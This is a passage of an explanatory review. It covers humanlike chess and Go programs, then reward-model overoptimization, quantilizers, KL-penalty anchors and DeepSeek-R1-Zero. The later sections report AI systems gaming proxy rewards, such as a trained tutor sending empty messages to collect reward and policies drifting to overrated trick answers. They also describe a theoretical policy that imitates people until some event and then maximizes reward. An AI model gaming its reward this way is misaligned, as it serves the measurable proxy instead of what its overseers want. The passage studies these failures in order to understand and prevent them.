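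Search doesn't change the time predictions, since Allie uses them to decide how long to search. Search could change how often Allie reaches a position worth resigning, but Zhang, Jacob and colleagues didn't test this. Self-play provides no human thinking times or resignations to learn from.

### Earlier moves and plans

The player who expected an instant capture was judging whether Allie had a plan. Researchers test for plans less directly, by checking whether earlier positions help predict the next move. Monroe and colleagues found that giving a small version of Maia-3 the seven preceding positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and that adding even earlier positions didn't improve it further.

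The gain was largest at low ratings and shrank steadily as ratings rose. We would expect the opposite if it came mainly from plans, since strong players presumably plan further ahead. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier positions contain information about the player, which helps most when play is inconsistent.

Other studies report larger gains. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the previous 12 half-moves raised the original Maia's accuracy by about three points. Otter's gain of more than five points, mentioned earlier, is probably an overestimate because its baseline was weak. Without history or clock times, Otter matched only 47.6% of moves, whereas Maia-2's reported accuracy from the position alone is 53.3%.

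Otter's results in the opening also suggest a weak baseline. Over each player's first five moves, adding history and clock times raised accuracy from 39.5% to 52.1%. That early in a game, one can nearly always work out the earlier moves from the position, so a record of them should add very little. The version without history had probably learned the openings badly.

Most of the benefit comes from the most recent moves. Tarun Kumar S found that Otter scored 54.0% with the last five moves and 55.2% with the last 20. This fits short-term intentions, such as following up a threat, better than long strategic plans. It also fits the simpler explanation that people pay most attention to where something has just happened on the board.

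Search probably weakens the influence of earlier moves. An engine's evaluation depends almost entirely on the current position, so the more weight a program gives that evaluation, the less the earlier moves should matter. No published test seems to have measured this. Even when Allie played without search, an opponent rated 1940 said that it sometimes made unobvious moves "with no clear 'plan'".

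### Local fights in Go

Human Go players tend to finish a fight in one part of the board before moving to another, while an engine leaves a fight when a move elsewhere is worth more. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Improvement of Move Naturalness for Playing Good-Quality Games with Middle-Level Players*, measured this difference using the straight-line distance between each move and the one before it. Middle-ranking players averaged 3.4 intersections, while KataGo, with 1,000 simulations, averaged 4.6.

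We might expect a network trained on human games to pick up the habit. In their study of KataGo's human network, Hsueh and Ikeda used a distance that Go players find more natural. For two moves dx columns and dy rows apart, it is

|dx| + |dy| + max(|dx|, |dy|)

so a neighbouring point is at distance 2. When the network sampled moves from its policy, it played much further from the last move than people of the same rank did.

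The researchers corrected this by multiplying each move's probability by a weight that depends on its distance d from the last move, then rescaling:

weight = 0.1 + m · (14 − d), for d between 4 and 14

Moves closer than 4 get the same weight as a move at 4, and moves further than 14 get a weight of 0.1. The constant m sets the strength of the correction. Its value for each rank is the one that best reproduced people's average distance.

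| Rank | People's distance | Network's distance | Corrected distance | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 6.56 | 11.58 | 6.46 | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| 7 kyu | 6.84 | 10.74 | 6.75 | 46.6% | 51.8% |
| 1 kyu | 7.24 | 10.70 | 7.30 | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| 6 dan | 7.95 | 10.22 | 8.13 | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| 9 dan | 8.77 | 10.44 | 8.75 | 56.3% | 57.8% |

In one game between 1-kyu players, Black moved on the right side, where the two had been fighting, and White replied directly next to that move. The network had assigned a probability of 7.7% to this reply and 72.0% to a valuable move elsewhere. After the correction, these probabilities were 41.3% and 24.1%.

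A gain of nearly seven points at 16 kyu is very large for this field, especially from a formula with one adjustable constant. The correction hardly changed the strength of play, so locality seems to be largely a matter of playing style.

The network may have missed the habit because it lacked information about where the opponent had just played. Hsueh and Ikeda note that, unlike Maia, it doesn't receive the preceding board positions. An older network that apparently does receive them, trained on strong amateurs' games, played closer to the last move. The researchers leave the cause open, but if this explanation is right, much of the value of giving a Go network earlier positions comes from showing it where the last move was.

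Stronger players play further from the previous move, which makes their play more like the engine's. Nobody seems to have measured how far from the previous move KataGo plays when it combines its human network with the engine's evaluations.

### Predicting mistakes and filtering them out

A program can try to predict that a person is about to blunder, or which blunder the person will make. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) approaches the first task through the difficulty of the position. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, the position's *blunder potential* is b/n, the chance that a random move would be a blunder. The same calculation one move later indicates how hard the blunders are to recognize:

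β₁ = (blunders available to the opponent after a blunder) / (all the opponent's legal replies)

Both counts cover all the positions that the player's blunders can lead to. When β₁ is high, most replies fail to punish the mistake, so the player can easily overlook the danger. Taking the pawn on e5 in the opening trap is tempting because Black has to find the queen move to punish it.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to make a serious mistake, and the best was right up to 71.7% of the time. Always giving the more common of the two answers would be right at least half the time, so the best network improved on that by at most 21.7 percentage points. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) sets the same task for professional Go, where top players deliberately steer opponents towards positions where mistakes are likely.

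Predicting the exact mistake is harder. Maia managed it for about a quarter of terrible blunders. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and says all such models share this limitation. He argues that blunders are rare and so have little influence on training. But a model can give blunders the right probabilities and still never rank one first. If 70% of players find the right move and the other 30% split among ten different blunders, a perfect model will rank the right move first. To show a bias, he would have to compare the total probability Otter gives to blunders with how often people make them.

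Mistakes also reveal a player's level. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, estimated the rank of Go players from their moves, using three kinds of evidence:

- a score from a network trained to tell ranks apart
- the probabilities that human policies of ten different ranks gave to the player's moves
- the number of points the moves lost, according to an engine

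With ten games per player, the method identified the player's rank group, out of 11, 79.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.0% without the human policies but was 79.8% without the engine's figures. The size of a player's mistakes therefore adds almost nothing to the other evidence, while the kind of moves the player chooses still helps. This means a program could have the right rating but make different mistakes from human players at that rating.

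Search tends to remove typical errors, including small ones. In one position described by Hsueh and Ikeda, a network trained on strong players' games gave a probability of 54.8% to a natural move that connected two groups of stones. KataGo's search tried this move only three times in 1,000 simulations, because it was 2.6 points worse than the best move. Their program ignored moves tried so rarely and instead played an advanced move that the human-trained network had given 7.2% and that middle-ranking players would find difficult.

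Anchoring the search to a human policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as Jacob and colleagues' results for 1100-rated players showed.

### Recognizing individual players

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and Sen (2022) trained a network to identify chess players by the style of their moves. Given 100 games by a player, it picked the right person from thousands of candidates 98% of the time. It also worked on grandmasters, although it was trained only on amateurs' games.

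*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes copies of Maia, each trained further on one person's games. Each copy predicted its own player's moves 4–5 points better than other people's. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the researchers could identify the player with 98.3% accuracy by finding the copy that best predicted the moves. With only ten games and the first 30 half-moves of each removed, accuracy fell to 11%, still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing.

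A small difference in style can be enough to identify a player reliably. A hundred games contain about 4,000 moves by each player, and chance changes a network's accuracy over that many moves by only about 0.8 percentage points. An advantage of 4–5 points is therefore easy to detect, though it affects fewer than one move in 20.

The same paper argues that mistakes identify players best, because accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9% in a test designed to isolate mistakes. The difference is two or three players out of 400, so the evidence is thin.

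According to Carlson, training a separate copy for each person takes at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the ordinary Maia often predicts better than the copy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduces Maia4All, which first learns the styles of a set of well-documented players, then starts its model of each new player from the most similar of them. Sogliuzzo and colleagues say it needs about 2,500 games for each of the original players but as few as 20 for a new one.

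Matilda instead represents each player by a profile of 32 numbers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Carlson measured how much this profile lowered NLL compared with a generic one.

| Rating | Reduction in NLL from knowing the player |
|---|---|
| 1000–1250 | 1.39% |
| 2250–2500 | 0.28% |
| 2500–2600 | 0.29% |
| 2700–2800 | 0.25% |
| 2800–2900 | 0.47% |
| 2900–3000 | 1.46% |
| Above 3000 | 1.12% |

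Knowing the player helps most at the lowest and highest ratings, probably for different reasons. Carlson suggests that weaker players choose from a wider range of moves, which leaves more room for personal habits. Maia-3 makes poor use of ratings above 2600, so the profile there also has to convey how strong the player is. Carlson fitted the profiles below 2500 by a different procedure, so the table's results below and above that rating aren't strictly comparable.

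A new player's profile began to help after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. With only ten moves, it made predictions 0.8% worse. Carlson could avoid this by starting from the average profile of players with similar ratings, which improved predictions by 0.8% before he fitted any moves. But the resulting profiles revealed much more about the player's rating, so some of that gain may reflect playing strength rather than style.

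Personal style shows most in the opening, where the profile lowered NLL by 1.35% over the first ten half-moves. The profile helped more with castling and quiet pawn moves than with checks, and it made predictions slightly worse when players had less than ten seconds left. Style here seems to consist largely of favourite openings and other unforced choices, which people make when they have time. Unanchored RL would put these choices at risk, since it can reduce a varied opening repertoire to a single sequence.

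The effect of search on personal style is unclear. With search, Sogliuzzo and colleagues' imitations of world champions matched fewer of the champions' moves but came closer to them on a measure of style. Even then, the average difference between an imitation and its champion was 0.101, the same as the difference between the two most similar champions. Two sets of one champion's games never differed by more than 0.069. The researchers compared each program only with the champion it was meant to imitate, so search could have made the programs play more like champions in general.

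### What opponents notice

In 1948, before his better-known test based on conversation, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by how it played chess. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) explains that chess suited him because players can exchange moves in writing, without seeing each other. The judge would play against the machine and against a "rather poor" human player.

The people who played Allie on Lichess knew it was a program. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues invited them to fill in a survey after each game. Among respondents who had played Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed that it was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The gap was wider for enjoyment, at 38.6% against 27.5%. Players chose whether to answer, and some may have preferred an opponent closer to their own strength, so the survey is weak evidence that Allie plays more like a person.

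Knowing that they were playing a machine clearly influenced some players' answers. The 2004-rated player who criticized Allie for trading pieces when behind added that he wouldn't have suspected anything in a normal game. Others complained of blunders late in the game, although Allie predicts human moves more accurately as games go on. Both can be true because late positions often have only a few sensible moves, which raises accuracy, but a single mistake there may decide the game. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues recommend a proper Turing test, in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person.

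A player rated 1139 said that a novice might overlook a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) but would never give up a queen for no reason. He had seen weakened versions of Stockfish make such absurd mistakes, but had not seen Allie make them.

Some researchers use a network instead of human judges. Hsueh and Ikeda score the naturalness of Go moves with a network trained on strong players' games, and report that its scores reflect experts' opinions. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but a network can't penalize faults it shares with the program. KataGo's human network, for example, would probably not have given low scores to moves far from the last one.

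In the table below, "not measured" marks features that no study seems to have tested in that kind of program.

| Feature | Imitation | Anchored search | Unanchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Correlation of 0.70 with people's times | Uses the imitator's predictions; effect on timing not measured | Not measured |
| Resignation | Matches 86% of human resignations, with few false ones | Not measured | Not measured |
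| Dependence on earlier moves | Earlier positions add 1.4 points of accuracy in Maia-3 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Staying near the last move in Go | Poor in KataGo's human network, but easy to correct | Not measured | Weaker than in people |
| Typical mistakes | Predicts about a quarter of terrible blunders exactly | Removes many, including some that weak players really make | Removes most; models weak players poorly |
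| Personal style | Copies trained on one player predict that player 4–5 points better than others | Conflicting: fewer matching moves, but a closer overall mix | Not measured |

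## Why staying close to human behaviour does not secure human aims

In chess and Go, the rules define winning, so a program that wins more games has done better at the task. Few other tasks have rules that define success. To train a language model to give helpful answers, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A language model can raise this score without giving better answers.

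In chess, an anchor to human play mainly preserves the style of play. With a proxy reward, developers also rely on the anchor to preserve the aim. People leave much unsaid when they set a goal, but they rarely do anything disastrous to reach one. Someone told to make money on the stock market won't normally crash it, even though the instruction doesn't forbid it. A policy that stays close to what people do should share their restraint, even if nobody writes it down.

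### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized this argument in a 2016 paper. She proposed the *quantilizer*, a program that ranks possible human actions by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take each action. It imitates people when q is 1, and picks from the highest-scoring tenth of human behaviour when q is 0.1.

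If people take action a with probability τ(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability τ(a)/q if it is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people. Suppose that each action also has a hidden cost C(a), never negative, that the proxy leaves out. Then the quantilizer's policy π satisfies

Σ π(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · C(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a quantilizer with q = 0.01, whose expected cost is at most 100 times that of imitating people. This limit is useful even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is, as long as people's own behaviour keeps it low.

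The table below uses a hypothetical case in which people cause a certain disaster once in a million decisions and the proxy rewards of their actions follow a bell curve. The last two columns compare the highest possible disaster rate for the quantilizer with the highest possible rate for any policy at the same KL divergence from human behaviour, KL(π‖τ).

| q | Average proxy reward (standard deviations above people's) | KL(π‖τ) | Highest rate, quantilizer | Highest rate, any policy at this KL |
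|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 nearly doubles the average proxy reward but multiplies the maximum possible disaster rate by 100. The rate reaches that maximum only if the disastrous action also earns a top score, which can easily happen because ignoring a cost often makes a high score easier to reach. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that this kind of adjustment seems to improve performance until the program fails, possibly without warning.

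The last column shows that a limit on KL divergence is a much weaker safeguard. KL divergence is an average over all of a policy's actions, so a policy can stay within the limit and still make one terrible action common. A quantilizer can't do this, because the same cap applies to each action separately.

*When to use quantilization* explains that no other rule gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people, all the hidden harm might come from that action. A program that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then always takes the highest-scoring one has this problem. Among rules that stay within this 1/q limit, quantilizing gets the most proxy reward.

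The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are always harmful. If some ordinary human actions have large benefits that the proxy omits, a quantilizer may stop taking them, and only plain imitation is safe. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. With q at 0.1, a quantilizer making ten decisions in a row can be up to ten billion times as likely as people to take a particular sequence of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to such sequences, assuming that harms at different steps are independent, and shows that finding the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

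*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more basic objection, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its human model to the extent that it is more powerful. If only one person in a million would think of the solution to some problem, q has to be near one in a million before the quantilizer is likely to find it. With q that small, the guarantee allows the disaster in the table to happen every time. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

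### The score rises and the answers get worse

Taylor's guarantee limits the damage, but it doesn't describe how true quality changes as optimization increases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a trick answer 2% of the time. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model overrates the trick and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Applying the anchored-policy formula from the section on search to these scores gives the following results.

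| Anchor weight λ | KL from the original | Trick answers | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Proxy only | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimization first replaces mediocre answers with good ones, which raises both scores. Once few mediocre answers remain, the only way to gain more proxy reward is to give the trick answer, much as an overvalued fourth move came to dominate in the earlier chess example.

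In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy using either RL or *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

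They expressed the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- RL: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), while the proxy reward keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data led to higher gold rewards.

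Adding a KL penalty to RL made the policy stop closer to its starting point, but its gold reward at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Such a penalty helps only if it stops the policy near the point where gold reward peaks, and developers can't locate that point if they can measure only the proxy.

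Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

Later work showed that the problem doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same RL formula fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

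Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

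where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 · ln N) standard deviations above the average, so each further comparison adds less.

The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. If every answer is relevant, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit on the gain by just 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, though ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

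A gold model is only a substitute for people. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, an error that the paper's curves do not measure.

### When a tiny divergence is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a cautious developer who chooses a very small KL budget can still fail to get even the modest gain these curves suggest. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

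They treat the proxy reward as the true utility V plus an error X. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a *heavy-tailed* one, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the anchor the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. A new policy behaves like the anchor, except that it gives answers with errors above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. When t is 1,000, the new policy gives such answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the anchor is 0.15. When t is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is 0.0003. The policy is then almost identical to the anchor and hardly more useful, but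 its average proxy reward is still at least about 10 higher.

If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same trick would need a divergence of about 10 for both values of t, so the anchor would impose a real penalty. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make true utility arbitrarily high.

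Researchers tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

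Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling curves of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. If the model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, those answers will get the highest scores, even if the errors at each level of quality are light-tailed and average zero.

A limit on the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Chess and Go have such a limit, since no result counts for more than a win. In other tasks, a limit can introduce a new error. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

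### Close to the imitator, far from the person

So far the anchor has been the human policy itself. In practice, developers anchor to a network trained to imitate people from limited data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to this network while behaving very differently from the people the network imitates.

Part of the problem comes from the direction of the KL divergence. KL(people‖imitator) and KL(policy‖imitator) can both be small while KL(policy‖people) is large. Suppose the imitator gives a 1% probability to an action that people never take, but otherwise matches them. KL(people‖imitator), which imitation training tries to reduce, is only about 0.01, and a policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL(policy‖imitator) of zero. Yet KL(policy‖people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what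 people never do.

RL can turn such a small discrepancy into a large one. The argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, because it has no record of what they do there.
2. RL can find these actions and make them common, at a KL cost that depends on how much probability the imitator gave them.
3. The rule "get as much reward as possible" is short, however elaborate the resulting behaviour.
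4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations gives short rules more probability than long ones, so it is especially slow to rule out reward-seeking.

To prove a theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the human record. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. One program might imitate people forever, while another imitates them until some event E and then maximizes the proxy reward. If E has never happened, both programs predict the record equally well, so no amount of past data can distinguish them.

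If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. A policy that follows the second program after E then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14, the natural logarithm of a million, however long it runs. By the theorem, for every event that hasn't happened yet, some policy gets nearly the maximum proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence within a limit set mainly by the lengths of the programs that describe the event and the reward.

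The budget is small if the event is simple. More training data helps only by using up simple events, and there are always new ones. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

In a practical test, a language model was trained to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was higher when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student and served as the anchor. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20.

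The trained teachers often learned to send empty messages. An empty message tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher first sent empty messages. After a few of them, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing added almost no divergence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the one trained with the smaller KL budget 85% of the time, and to the one trained with the larger budget 89% of the time.

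With a budget of 10, a policy can always do something that the anchor does in only about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. But Mixtral's training data presumably included broken and repetitive transcripts from the web, so silence may have been less unusual in that data than in real teaching. The experiment also didn't test the third step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

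Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of silence as shorter ones. A low average divergence per word can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every model of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. As long as one of these models is accurate, the imitator never overstates how likely people are to do something. An optimized model that stays close to this imitator is then guaranteed to stay at least as close to people.

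The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks a person for help. It asks less often as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to build a good practical version, and the method would also limit how far a program could surpass people. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

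A different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is worse than limiting KL divergence. Even with a perfect human anchor, optimizing under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action the anchor never takes.

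Cohen's theorem and the heavy-tail result prove that bad policies exist close to the anchor, but training may not find them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that catastrophic proxies can pass a wide class of alignment tests, but acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how likely they are. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. A general preference for simplicity doesn't settle this, because which proxies count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

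Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that pursuing a fixed goal of this kind tends to end in catastrophe once a system is capable enough, even where simple or random behaviour would be safe. They also find that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This result supports the idea behind quantilizers, but developers would still have to find the right amount.

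### Improving a policy in steps people endorse

Paul Christiano has proposed a way to go beyond imitation without maximizing a proxy reward. In his 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he compares it to AlphaGo Zero's self-play cycle, in which the network keeps learning to predict the moves its own tree search chooses.

*Iterated amplification* keeps this cycle but replaces the tree search with something closer to careful human thought. Suppose the first policy imitates a person answering questions. Asked whether a town should build a bridge, the system would split the question into parts, such as cost, traffic and alternatives. Copies of the policy would answer each part, and the system would combine the answers. The network would then learn to give the combined answer directly, and the next round could handle harder questions.

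*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops a method for training models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The method is meant to make each improvement one that people would endorse, not to keep the final policy close to human behaviour. After many rounds of improvement, the model's answers could be far better than any person's and quite unlike what a person would write.

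The plan assumes that the first policy is already close to wanting what people want, that hard problems break down into parts it can handle, and that combining the parts preserves its aims. Christiano says that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve those aims, but he hopes that letting a policy "think longer" would.

The network must also imitate the improved system faithfully. Cohen and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the network could match the system on every question it has seen and still behave differently in new situations. Errors could also build up. If each round had a 1% chance of corrupting the policy's aims, the chance of corruption over 50 rounds would be 39%. A commenter on Christiano's post considered this imitation step the hardest part of the plan. Another pointed to possible remedies, including training on deliberately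 difficult cases and inspecting the network's internal workings.

Safeguards could make the method slow. The first commenter saw only a 5% chance that it could produce a generally capable system in at most twice the time needed for an unrestricted one. Christiano had earlier been more hopeful, writing that the basic strategy had a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually producing safe agents as capable as the best trained by ordinary RL.

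AlphaGo Zero is better evidence that the cycle is powerful than that it is safe. Every simulated game of Go ends with a winner, and that result corrects the network when its judgments drift. A chain of questions and answers has no such check, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. AlexMennen (2018) adds in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating its ability from its aims. A stronger AlphaGo Zero is automatically better at what its developers wanted, so its success can't show whether repeated amplification would preserve an aim that the rules of a game don't supply.

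## Language models trained past imitation

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to imitate a vast collection of mostly human text by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word), much as Maia learns to predict the next move. Developers then train it further with RL. The reward comes from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests. Many developers also add a KL penalty for diverging from the model as it was before RL, which serves as the anchor.

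### A whole answer as one move

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out the policy that such training aims for, treating a complete answer as a single move. This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, which is the anchored-policy formula from chess with reward in place of value. They interpret this as updating a belief, with the earlier model as the initial belief about what to write and the reward as the evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain.

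With no penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. This would be bad even if the reward were perfect, because a model asked for a story would write the same one every time. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse, with repetitive or less fluent text, in translation, summarization and code generation.

Developers can also aim for the same policy without RL. If the only requirement is that answers contain no swearing, developers can sample answers from the earlier model and discard any that contain it. The remaining answers keep their relative probabilities. This method leaves the network unchanged, as anchored search does in chess.

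### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Maia imitates players of a stated rating, but a pretrained language model imitates a mixture of novelists, programmers, students and people arguing online, and the prompt determines which of them it resembles. Staying close to this mixture doesn't keep a model close to any particular person. The anchor may be a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions, in which case the penalty preserves the results of that training too.

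The reward is also less certain than in chess, where nobody disputes who won. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which hired judges agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Their agreement with researchers was 77% in one project and 63% in another. No reward model can match the preferences of people who disagree this much.

Language also has no good equivalent of the game archive. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts human text, but most tasks have no rating scale and no record of what people of known skill did at each step. Most text is a finished product. A textbook proof omits the failed attempts, just as a game record omits the moves a player considered and rejected. When a model learns to reason at length before answering, researchers have little human writing to compare its reasoning with.

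### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training it from a pretrained model without first showing it examples of human reasoning, because they suspected that such examples would limit what it could discover. The model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer. It earned reward only for a correct answer and for using the required format.

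For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

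On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" became much more frequent after training step 8,000. The developers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain part of that increase.

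People found the reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training included a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, but its weight was only 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, which allowed about 25 replacements over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes but did not keep the model near its pretrained starting point, much like AlphaZero's penalty for departing from its own latest policy.

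Mixing languages may have helped the model reason, or the reward may simply not have discouraged mixing. To test how consistency affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. With the extra reward, the language stayed consistent, maths results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. Mixing seems to have brought little benefit, at least in this small model.

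*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as RL progressed, models' reasoning drifted back to the language that dominated their pretraining, and their performance in languages with little training text fell sharply. A likely reason is that models reason best in the language they have seen most, so reasoning in that language earns more reward.

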